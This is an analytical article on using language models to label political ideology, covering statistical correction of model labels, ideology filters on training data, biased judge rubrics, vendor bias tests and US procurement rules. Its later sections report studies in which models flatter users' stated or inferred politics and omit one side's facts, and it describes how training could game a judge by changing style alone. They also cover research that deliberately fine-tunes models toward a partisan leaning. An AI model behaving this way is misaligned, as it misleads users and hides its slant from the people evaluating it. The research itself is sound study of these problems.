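The model's labels get more weight the better they predict the human ones. For the speeches, the weight $\hat\lambda$ is 0.73, and the margin falls slightly, to 2.9 points.

### Correcting each text's label

Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, corrects the data before the analysis, which makes it convenient for regressions with several variables. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The procedure has four steps:

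1. Draw texts for human labelling at random, recording each text's probability $\pi_i$ of being chosen. Every text needs some chance.
2. Use the human-labelled texts to train a simple statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the party. Call its prediction $\hat g_i$. Each text's prediction has to come from a version trained without that text.
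3. Replace every label with a corrected value, where $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if not:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat g_i\right)$$

4. Use $\tilde Y_i$ in the regression, or average it over all the texts to estimate a share.

Suppose people label 100 of 10,000 texts, so $\pi$ is 0.01, and the prediction for one kind of text is 0.7. A text of this kind without a human label keeps the value 0.7. One that people labelled right-wing gets 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 30.7, and one that they labelled otherwise gets 0.7 − 100 × 0.7 = −69.3. These values make no sense as labels for single texts, but their average is right because each human-labelled text represents 100 texts. If only half of the texts of this kind are really right-wing, the corrected values average 0.5 over repeated samples, even though the prediction was 0.7.

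Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On misinformation, the language model's labels were 78% accurate. The share estimated from these labels without correction was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With DSL, the interval contained the true share 96% of the time.

Both methods require a random sample of texts for human labelling. If researchers label the most interesting texts, or whichever ones load first, they don't know each text's probability of being selected, which the formulas require. With PPI, researchers also shouldn't use the same human labels to choose the prompt, because the chosen prompt's errors would then look smaller than they are. DSL allows researchers to sample difficult texts more often, as long as they know the selection probabilities.

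### What correction costs

A corrected estimate usually has a much wider margin of error than an uncorrected one. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives an example from speeches about immigrants in the US Congress, where correction raised the standard error of a difference in tone from 0.003 to 0.020. The smaller figure overstated the precision of the estimate because it did not account for the model's bias.

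Wider margins of error make real differences easier to miss. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction lowered the false positive rate to about the intended 5% in the best case, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

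*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. On average over four datasets, PPI and DSL both gave estimates closer to those from labelling every text by hand than a small set of expert labels gave alone. DSL did better than PPI on average, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

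The two studies measure success differently, and an estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming statistically significant. The benefit also depends on how well the model predicts the human labels in each task. A researcher can check whether the model's labels help by calculating the margin of error with and without them. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top answer may help too, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

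### When the human labels are wrong

In the PPI formula, the model's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average its bias cancels, leaving the average human label. If the human coders have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, the correction will estimate true shares of 60% and 40% as 55% and 40%, however many texts the coders label. Party names sway people as well as models, so if the coders can see them, the correction will keep the coders' bias. The names should therefore be hidden from both the coders and the model.

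*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes correcting the human labels as well. Ordinary coders label a random sample of texts, and an expert reviews a random subset of that sample. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's, applying the DSL formula both times. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts, provided the coders' labels were informative.

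For this method, texts on which coders agree also need some chance of expert review, because two coders can make the same mistake. Many teams send the expert only the texts on which coders disagree. Even with the wider review, the method only recovers the label that the expert procedure would have assigned. If the experts place the political centre too far to the left, the corrected results will have the same bias.

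Nakamura and colleagues object to treating any single label as the truth when a text has more than one defensible reading. They propose reporting a range, found by counting all such ambiguous texts first as 0 and then as 1. Suppose 10% of the sentences from each of two parties are ambiguous, and 50% of party A's and 35% of party B's are clearly right-wing. A's right-wing share is then between 50% and 60%, B's is between 35% and 45%, and A's lead is between 5 and 25 points. If 20% of each party's sentences were ambiguous instead, A's lead would be between −5 and 35 points, and we could no longer tell from the labels which party is further right.

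## How do ideology labels shape the way models are trained and tested?

Ideology labels can also affect what a language model learns. A developer can score texts or answers with a classifier, drop some or reward others according to the score, and train a model on the result. This can be silent steering, in which an ideology label changes a later step of a system and the people affected never see the label. Readers can dispute the "Center Left" label that the Los Angeles Times prints above a column, but if a developer dropped the same column from its training data because of a label, neither the columnist nor the model's users would know.

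### A filter that misplaces the centre

Suppose a developer wants to keep extreme political texts out of its training data. It has equal numbers of texts at each whole-number position from −7 (left) to 7 (right), and it drops every text that a classifier scores below −5 or above 5. An accurate classifier removes the texts at 6 and 7 on both sides, and the remaining texts average 0.

If the classifier scores every text one point too far right, the texts at 5, 6 and 7 score 6, 7 and 8, and the filter drops them all. On the left, it drops only the texts at −7, which score −6. The kept texts run from −6 to 4 and average −1, so the classifier's rightward error leaves a collection that leans left.

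Checking the kept texts with the same classifier wouldn't reveal the problem. Their scores run from −5 to 5 and average exactly 0, so the filtered collection looks balanced.

The shift is smaller if extreme texts are rare. With eight texts at 0, seven each at −1 and 1, and so on down to one each at −7 and 7, the kept texts average about −0.5. The shift is also smaller if the filter removes only texts far out on the scale, because there are few of them.

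### Left and right in the training data

Developers of some open models publish their training data, so outsiders can label it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew samples from six datasets behind the models OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Four of the datasets are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The other two are for post-training, which turns the result into an assistant. The documents classified as left- or right-leaning were a small minority everywhere, but the left-leaning ones were always more numerous:

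| Dataset | Stage | Left | Right | Left labels per right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | pre-training | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | pre-training | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | pre-training | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | pre-training | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT-Mix | post-training | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| DPO-Mix | post-training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

These labels come from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which worked without examples. Ceron and colleagues chose it after testing several models on 900 American news articles that people had labelled. This is how it classified them:

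| Human label | Model: left | Model: neutral | Model: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 66% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Neutral | 14.1% | 80% | 5.5% |
| Right | 5.6% | 28% | 66% |

Ceron and colleagues find it encouraging that the model rarely confused left with right. But its errors on neutral articles matter more, because it classified more than 90% of the documents in every dataset as neutral. It mislabeled neutral articles as left 2.6 times as often as it mislabeled them as right. If most of the documents it labeled left or right were really neutral, these errors alone would produce a left-to-right ratio of about 2.6, which is close to what Ceron and colleagues measured in all four pre-training datasets.

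The errors probably don't explain all of the lean to the left. Most web pages are much easier to recognise as neutral than news articles, and if the model had mislabelled 14.1% of them as left, it would have found more than three times as many left-leaning documents in Dolma as it did. Ceron and colleagues also checked for a lean without using the document labels, by looking at which documents came from news outlets with a known leaning. They gave more weight to right-leaning outlets because their list contained fewer of them. By this measure, 59% to 65% of the news documents in three pre-training datasets came from left-leaning outlets, or about 1.5 to 1.9 for each one from a right-leaning outlet. Together, these results are good evidence of a lean to the left, but it may be smaller than the labels indicate. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged documents would show how much smaller.

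The post-training ratios are too high to be explained the same way. But the post-training datasets consist largely of assistant-style answers, and the human-labelled test contained only news, so nobody knows how often the classifier mistakes a careful, neutral answer for a left-wing one.

### Do models repeat the politics of their data?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version. If a model agrees $A$ times and disagrees $D$ times, its stance on a statement is

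$$S = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

so 75 agreements and 25 disagreements give 0.5. For the datasets, they used the same formula with the numbers of documents that support and oppose a policy. On average, the stances of a model and its data correlated at 0.87 across the eight issues.

This result does not depend on the left–right labels. Llama labelled each document's stance on each policy separately. Its F1 against two students' labels on 200 documents averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.53 on law and order to 0.83 on migration.

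Ceron and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence that training data shapes a model's political stances, but note that it doesn't establish cause. They don't discuss the problem that the pre-training datasets contain almost the same stances. Those in Dolma and The Pile correlate at 0.99. OLMo 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in Dolma, which it was trained on, so they must also correlate at 0.80 or more with those in The Pile, which it wasn't trained on. A high correlation would therefore appear whichever of these datasets a model had learned from, and it can't show how a different mix of documents would have affected the model's stances.

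Before post-training, OLMo 2 already leaned the same way on most issues as it did afterward, though its answers were much less consistent. Post-training therefore can't be the only source of its stances.

As a possible remedy, Ceron and colleagues suggest removing heavily politicised text before pre-training, which requires a classifier. If a developer used theirs to drop everything labelled left or right from a set of 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing news articles, 32 left-wing and 28 right-wing articles would remain. The left-wing share of these articles would rise from 50% to 53%. The filter would also discard a fifth of the neutral articles.

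### Training a model on selected text

Changing the data and training on it is a more direct test. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, a study from 2024, used one language model to give another a political leaning. For a right-wing model they started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and for a left-wing one with posts from Democratic communities on Reddit. Llama3-70B then did nearly all the work:

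1. It removed posts that were of low quality or didn't fit the intended ideology.
2. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could be a response to.
3. It wrote two answers to each instruction, one that fit the ideology and one that opposed it.

Agiza and colleagues used these pairs to train two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. They adjusted only a small fraction of each model's parameters, which reduced the computation needed, and report that the training moved both models toward the intended ideology.

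One of their training pairs shows that an ideology label can teach a model more than political views. The instruction asks how the model makes sure that its sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred right-wing answer relies on institutions that share the speaker's values, and names Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites against one another. A model trained on this pair learns to avoid comparing sources as well as to sound conservative. Many conservatives do compare sources, so the model is learning Llama3-70B's portrayal of a right-winger.

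A second 2024 study, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, measured how little partisan material is enough to shift a model's answers left or right. Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, avoiding obvious party language. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic. GPT-4 classified the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and the score is the average of these values.

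Training GPT-3.5 on right-wing answers about race also moved its answers about science to the right. Its score rose from −0.82 to 0.69 on race and from −0.52 to 0.34 on science, even though Chen and colleagues had removed training questions that touched on other topics. As few as 100 partisan examples shifted a model's answers, as did a training set that was only 2% partisan.

GPT-4 wrote the training data and graded the results, so it may have given models high scores for imitating how it distinguishes left from right. Three human annotators and two other language models mostly agreed with its classifications, which reduces this concern. The trained models are also several generations old, and current ones may be harder or easier to shift.

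The two studies show that deliberately partisan examples can change a model's politics. Neither tests a filter intended to be neutral but slightly tilted. Such a filter removes real documents from one side more often than from the other, but the remaining texts still contain both sides, so the signal is much weaker than a thousand answers that all argue the same way. The arithmetic shows that the filter changes the data, but it is still an inference that the change is large enough to affect a finished model's answers. A developer could test this by training two copies of a small model, one on data from the original filter and one on data from the same filter with its scores shifted by a point.

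### When a balanced answer scores as left-wing

Ideology labels can also come from a judge model, which grades another model's answers. Developers use the grades to compare versions of a model, and can use them as rewards in training. A model trained on these grades will move toward the position the judge labels as neutral.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as union membership and surveillance cameras, and had three judge models grade the answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). They chose judges with different political leanings: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To check them, Khetan and Khetan had all three grade a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one:

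| Text | Average score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges clearly told the texts apart, but they placed the balanced one 15.5 points to the left. They also agreed more closely on the balanced text than on the other two. For the models' answers in the benchmark itself, agreement between judges was 0.84 to 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Such agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, as with the models that scored television news.

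With only one text of each kind, the problem could be that other readers wouldn't have considered this text balanced. But the scoring formula could also explain the result. The judges rate each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits instead of placing it directly on the left–right scale. The formula then subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up. Four of the five traits that count as left-wing, such as egalitarianism, have some political content. The fifth is "nuanced pragmatism", a tendency to weigh competing values and practical consequences. "Moral certainty" counts as right-wing.

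A balanced text nearly always weighs competing values and avoids certainty. Suppose it gets 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 6 for moral certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. With the weights of 0.875 and −1, its score is

$$0.875 \times (18 - 10) - 1 \times (6 - 10) = 11$$

so it scores 11 points to the left without having taken a position on anything.

The same two traits affect the benchmark's results. Averaged over all stages, Grok's ratings add up to −17.8, and its 17.87 for moral certainty is the highest of any model. With a neutral 10 on that trait, its total would have been −10.0. Claude's 27.6 points to the left include 6.8 for nuanced pragmatism. Some of the measured distance between the two models therefore reflects how firmly they argue rather than their politics.

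### Tuning a model to zero

A developer who treated zero on this scale as neutral would train the model away from balance, while the developer's reports would show that it had become perfectly neutral. The balanced text scores 15.5 and the right-leaning text scores −62.3, a distance of 77.8 points. If the scale is even between them, an answer that scores zero is about a fifth of the way (15.5/77.8) from the balanced text to the right-leaning one.

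The model could also reach zero without changing its politics. If its rating for nuanced pragmatism fell by 8 points and its rating for moral certainty rose by 8.5, its score would drop by 7 + 8.5 = 15.5 points. Training tends to favor the change that earns the reward most easily, which here could be giving the same opinions with fewer qualifications.

Using the average score of balanced texts as the target would solve the first problem, but it would require many texts that readers on both sides accept as balanced. Solving the second requires dropping the rubric traits that measure style.

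### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests that avoid placing answers on a left–right scale. Instead, their judge models look for specific behaviour.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 American topics. Each topic has five versions, from a strongly worded liberal question to a strongly worded conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) after looking for five faults:

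- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Every fault raises the score, so errors toward the left and right can't cancel each other out as they can on a left–right scale. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

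OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written to illustrate its own standards for objectivity. These answers don't score zero either, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. A score slightly above zero may be the best an answer can get, and training a model to score lower than the reference answers could make it worse by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people, and the grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored its own answers as well as those of the other models.

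OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be equal to 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning whether they are equally helpful and detailed. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge the opposing view and whether the model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

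A grader that compares two answers doesn't need a definition of the centre, but it can still be biased if it rates one side's arguments too highly. A grader that overrates left-wing essays would score two equally good essays as uneven, and a model trained on its grades would write better essays for the right than for the left.

Anthropic did more than OpenAI to check its grader. It regraded some of the answers with other models, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed on 85% in a similar task. Graders would often agree by chance, however, because most pairs pass. If each grader approves 90% of pairs, about the average score of the six models, they will agree on 82% by chance. Corrected for chance, 92% agreement is about 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

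Some of the disagreements were systematic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A user who asked for an argument and didn't get one would probably agree with Claude's grading, but a user who wants a chatbot to stay out of politics might not. Llama's low score depends partly on whether such pairs count as uneven.

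*Poli-Bias*, the study of countries in conflict mentioned earlier, used stronger checks on its judge. The judge came from a company whose models weren't being tested, and it graded every pair of answers twice, in a different order each time. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers then measured how much answers differed when they reworded only a prompt's opening sentence. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference on a 15-point scale. Without such a baseline, ordinary variation between two answers can look like unequal treatment.

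Another way to measure slant is to ask users. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured how slanted people find popular models' answers. Users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant. After a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. If the aim is a model that people across the political spectrum trust, their reactions are better evidence than another model's grades, though their perceptions can also be wrong, especially where one side disputes an established fact.

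### From test to training

Both companies connect these standards to training. OpenAI writes that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models on realistic questions, though it doesn't explain how it uses the scores in training.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that come closer to a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Rewarding this trait requires someone or something to estimate how political an answer sounds, so the training includes a form of ideology classification. If that estimate is tilted, the model could learn to compensate for the tilt, as in the example of tuning to zero. Anthropic has published the traits, but users can't see the individual judgements that rewarded one answer over another.

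Neither company's account shows that this has given a model a political tilt. To test for one, people or judges that had no part in the model's training would have to grade the finished model, because the training grader would tend to give high scores to whatever it had rewarded.

### What US procurement rules require

The US government now makes political neutrality a condition for buying language models. An executive order of July 2025 set the requirement, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply it. It defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Under this guidance, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks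 for those judgments or can readily see them.

Vought's memo requires agencies to ask vendors for four things: an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, its data or the system around it; resources for users; and a way to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies that want more may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo doesn't set a test, a scale or a passing score. In an analysis for Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

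When vendors test their own models, agencies get results they can't compare. OpenAI's score measures faults in single answers and Anthropic's measures differences between paired answers, so a 0.1 from OpenAI and an 89% from Anthropic don't show which model is more neutral. A vendor could also run several tests and submit the most flattering result. Under the memo, agencies should write the requirements into their contracts, with the right to terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

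The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May that agencies must enforce the two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Pentagon issued guidance on October 20, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* as a set of adaptable templates. The templates list the documents vendors are to provide, but none in Harper's account specifies a method of measurement.

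US agencies have moved toward official tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, ordered "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that would have allowed the government to test models with its own benchmarks. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected that without a definition of neutrality, officials would have wide discretion over which models pass, and developers might adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in power. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow.

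An official benchmark would make results comparable, but it would also give every vendor the same target. If its judge scored balanced answers as left-leaning, as PoliticsBench's judges did, companies that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to move their models to the right.

The rules are also poorly suited to finding silent steering in training data. Vought's prohibition covers judgments that developers encode intentionally, but the developer in the filter example meant to be fair to both sides. Agencies may ask about system prompts, content filters and any classifiers a reseller has added. The memo's examples of questions about training concern factual accuracy and work done abroad or for foreign regulators, not how the developer selected its texts. A developer could answer all of these questions truthfully without mentioning the filter it used on its training data.

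## How do a model's guesses about a user's or source's politics change its answers?

A chatbot can respond to someone's politics without producing an ideology score. Information about a user's politics can reach the model in three ways. A developer's software may classify the user as conservative, store that label and add it to later prompts. The user may say "I'm a conservative". Or the model may infer a political view from a hint, such as whether the user writes "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants".

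When a model guesses someone's politics from a hint, there is no record of the guess to check. An auditor with access to the system can look up a stored label, and users know what they have said about themselves. The model may form something like a political classification in its internal calculations, but the only visible sign of it is a different answer.

### When the user states a political view

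*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, mentioned earlier for the rightward shift it found, put a single sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Six models answered 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. This is how often their answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans':

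| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the person as an academic changed each model's share by no more than five points, so the shift came from the politics mentioned in the introduction rather than from the introduction itself.

The researchers suggest that progressives got much the same answers as people who gave no identity because the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no identity given, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. These results fit the explanation, but a model given no information about the questioner might instead name the answer it treats as correct.

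In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions after reading profiles of 2,700 invented users who differed in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had the largest effect in every model they analysed, while the other details had small and inconsistent effects. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

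This comparison excludes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with profiles. It failed more often when the profile was conservative, a difference in how it treats users that a comparison of average answers would miss.

### What ChatGPT inferred from four opinions

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested two ChatGPT features that carry information between conversations. Custom instructions are notes that users write about themselves, and memory stores details that ChatGPT saves from earlier chats. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of either Republicans or Democrats, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions in new chats.

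For one question, ChatGPT had to name three things we can do to improve the world. With the Republican opinions in its custom instructions, it recommended church programmes, innovation without too much regulation, and secure borders. With the Democratic opinions, it recommended universal education, action on climate change, and human rights. None of the four opinions concerned immigration, so the advice about borders suggests that ChatGPT had inferred a broader political outlook. But its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same with either set of opinions.

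The study is small, and ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the total number of distinct words across both. The average overlap between answers for the Republican and Democratic personas was 0.24, whether ChatGPT got the opinions from memory or from custom instructions. Between the memory and custom-instruction answers for the same persona, the overlap was 0.30 for the Democrat but only 0.23 for the Republican. Word overlap is therefore mixed evidence that a persona's politics affected the answers. The content of the answers is better evidence, and it would have been much stronger with several answers per persona.

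ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes to memory after one message, but saved nothing after 20 messages from the Republican persona opposing them. The researchers had to tell it directly to remember those views. With one account per persona, this difference could be chance, but it shows that a memory feature can pass on some of a user's views and not others.

### Two words for the same thing

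Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested a much smaller hint. They wrote pairs of questions on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and the questions in each pair differed only in politically contested terms. All ten models' answers moved toward the side that normally uses the term, by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale.

The new term reversed which side of the issue the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed too much for their average to represent any of them. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

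The reversal rate is less certain than the average shift. When the open-weight models answered in their own words, the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scored the answers. A model that answers inconsistently will also sometimes switch sides with no change in wording. These random changes would affect the average shift less, because they would go in both directions and roughly cancel out.

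It's harder to tell whether the models were guessing at the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't exact synonyms. "Illegal immigrants" emphasises that someone broke the law, and a model could respond to that emphasis without assuming anything about the user. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the user quote the term from someone else's leaflet. If the answer still shifted, the term itself would probably be the cause.

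The models' answers shifted even more, by 1.14 points on average, when the questions contained opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. But those questions give the model different things to consider, so the larger shift is weaker evidence about the effect of guessing a user's politics from wording.

Models can draw political conclusions from descriptions that contain no political label. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models adopt 200,000 invented personas and take the Political Compass test. The personas described things like jobs and interests, yet the answers of the largest models spread over as much as 49% of the compass. Adding an explicit right-authoritarian label moved all seven models' answers in that direction. However, the models were playing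 the personas, and a chatbot may draw on different associations when it answers a nurse than when it pretends to be one.

### A user's group and a user's opinion

A user's political group and opinions don't always match. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately by having 13 models comment on short news items built from 450 policy dilemmas. In one condition, the system prompt (instructions normally hidden from users) described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In another, the user gave a left- or right-leaning opinion without naming a group. A third condition combined the two.

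The prompt also told the models not to mention the user's social category. The experiment closely resembles silent steering, because a political label changes the answer but does not appear in it.

Three judge models scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right). These are the gaps between the responses to right-leaning and left-leaning users for three of the models:

| Model | Group label only | Opinion only |
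|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's answers closely followed the group label but moved away from the opinion, so a test using only opinions would have missed how strongly the model adapts. Across all 13 models, sensitivity to group labels and sensitivity to opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76.

When a user's stated opinion conflicted with their group label, some models fitted their answers to what people in that group usually think. If a user labelled as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right.

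The signals also made the models more likely to leave out one side's facts or arguments. The judges found such omissions in 9% of responses when the models were given no information about the user, 20% with a group label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both.

All these results depend on the judges. Fu and colleagues assume that any bias in the judges is about the same in every condition, so it cancels out in comparisons. That holds for a judge that places every response two points too far left, but not for one that exaggerates only one side. Suppose a model moves three points left from the center for liberals and three points right for conservatives, but the judge doubles every right-leaning score. The measured shifts are then three and six points, and the model seems to adapt twice as much to conservatives.

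Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may be uneven in this way. In a check of 100 responses to users with both signals, the judges' average scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.63. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 models tested. But an uneven scale would distort both columns of the table in much the same way, so it probably doesn't explain why models that react strongly to one signal tend to react weakly to the other.

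### Naming the source of a statement

Models also make assumptions about who wrote a text, and the party-cue experiments described earlier showed that these can affect the labels they assign. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether they also affect how much a model agrees with a statement. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with the statement attributed to different sources, such as "a person from France" or another language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

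When the prompt named no source, agreement between nearly every pair of models averaged over 90%. When it attributed the same statements to a person from China, all four models agreed with the statements less. The drop was largest on politics and international relations, where agreement fell by 24 percentage points for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, and by 14 for Grok 2. The drops for Mistral and o3-mini were below five points, and Mistral's was not statistically significant.

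One statement argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent country. Deepseek Reasoner gave it 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when described as "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. The model marked the statement down for not matching the political view it had inferred from the author's nationality.

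The statement about Taiwan is clear, and its author's nationality doesn't affect whether the argument is any good. Knowing the nationality therefore doesn't help to interpret the statement, whereas one could argue that party cues help to interpret ambiguous sentences. The effect also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with unattributed ones. All four models are from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't describe current systems.

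### Changing the model from the inside

All the experiments so far change the prompt and observe the answer. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, changed the calculations in between. The method starts with American lawmakers, whose ideology scores political scientists calculate from their votes. A simple formula learns to predict these scores from the numbers inside a model when it processes prompts about the lawmakers. The formula's coefficients, $\theta$, define a direction from liberal to conservative. While the model is working on a different task, the researcher pushes its internal numbers, $x$, along that direction:

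$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the normal spread of those numbers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model left and a positive one pushes it right.

Zhang tested three small models on 240 invented policy statements, pushing each model left or right along a learned direction. Llama-2 7B labelled most of the statements conservative when pushed left and liberal when pushed right, much as a person who moves left might see everyone else as further right. Qwen-2.5 7B mostly followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1 8B mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when pushed left, even though its direction was learned in the same way.

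Pushing Llama-2 to the left or right also changed how it rewrote text. Zhang asked it to make a statement on transgender rights politically neutral. Without a push, it wrote about balancing privacy with an inclusive environment. After a push to the left, it added a reference to "systemic oppression" but still presented the result as neutral. Pushes to the right made its rewrites more conservative overall, but its rewrite of this statement became incoherent.

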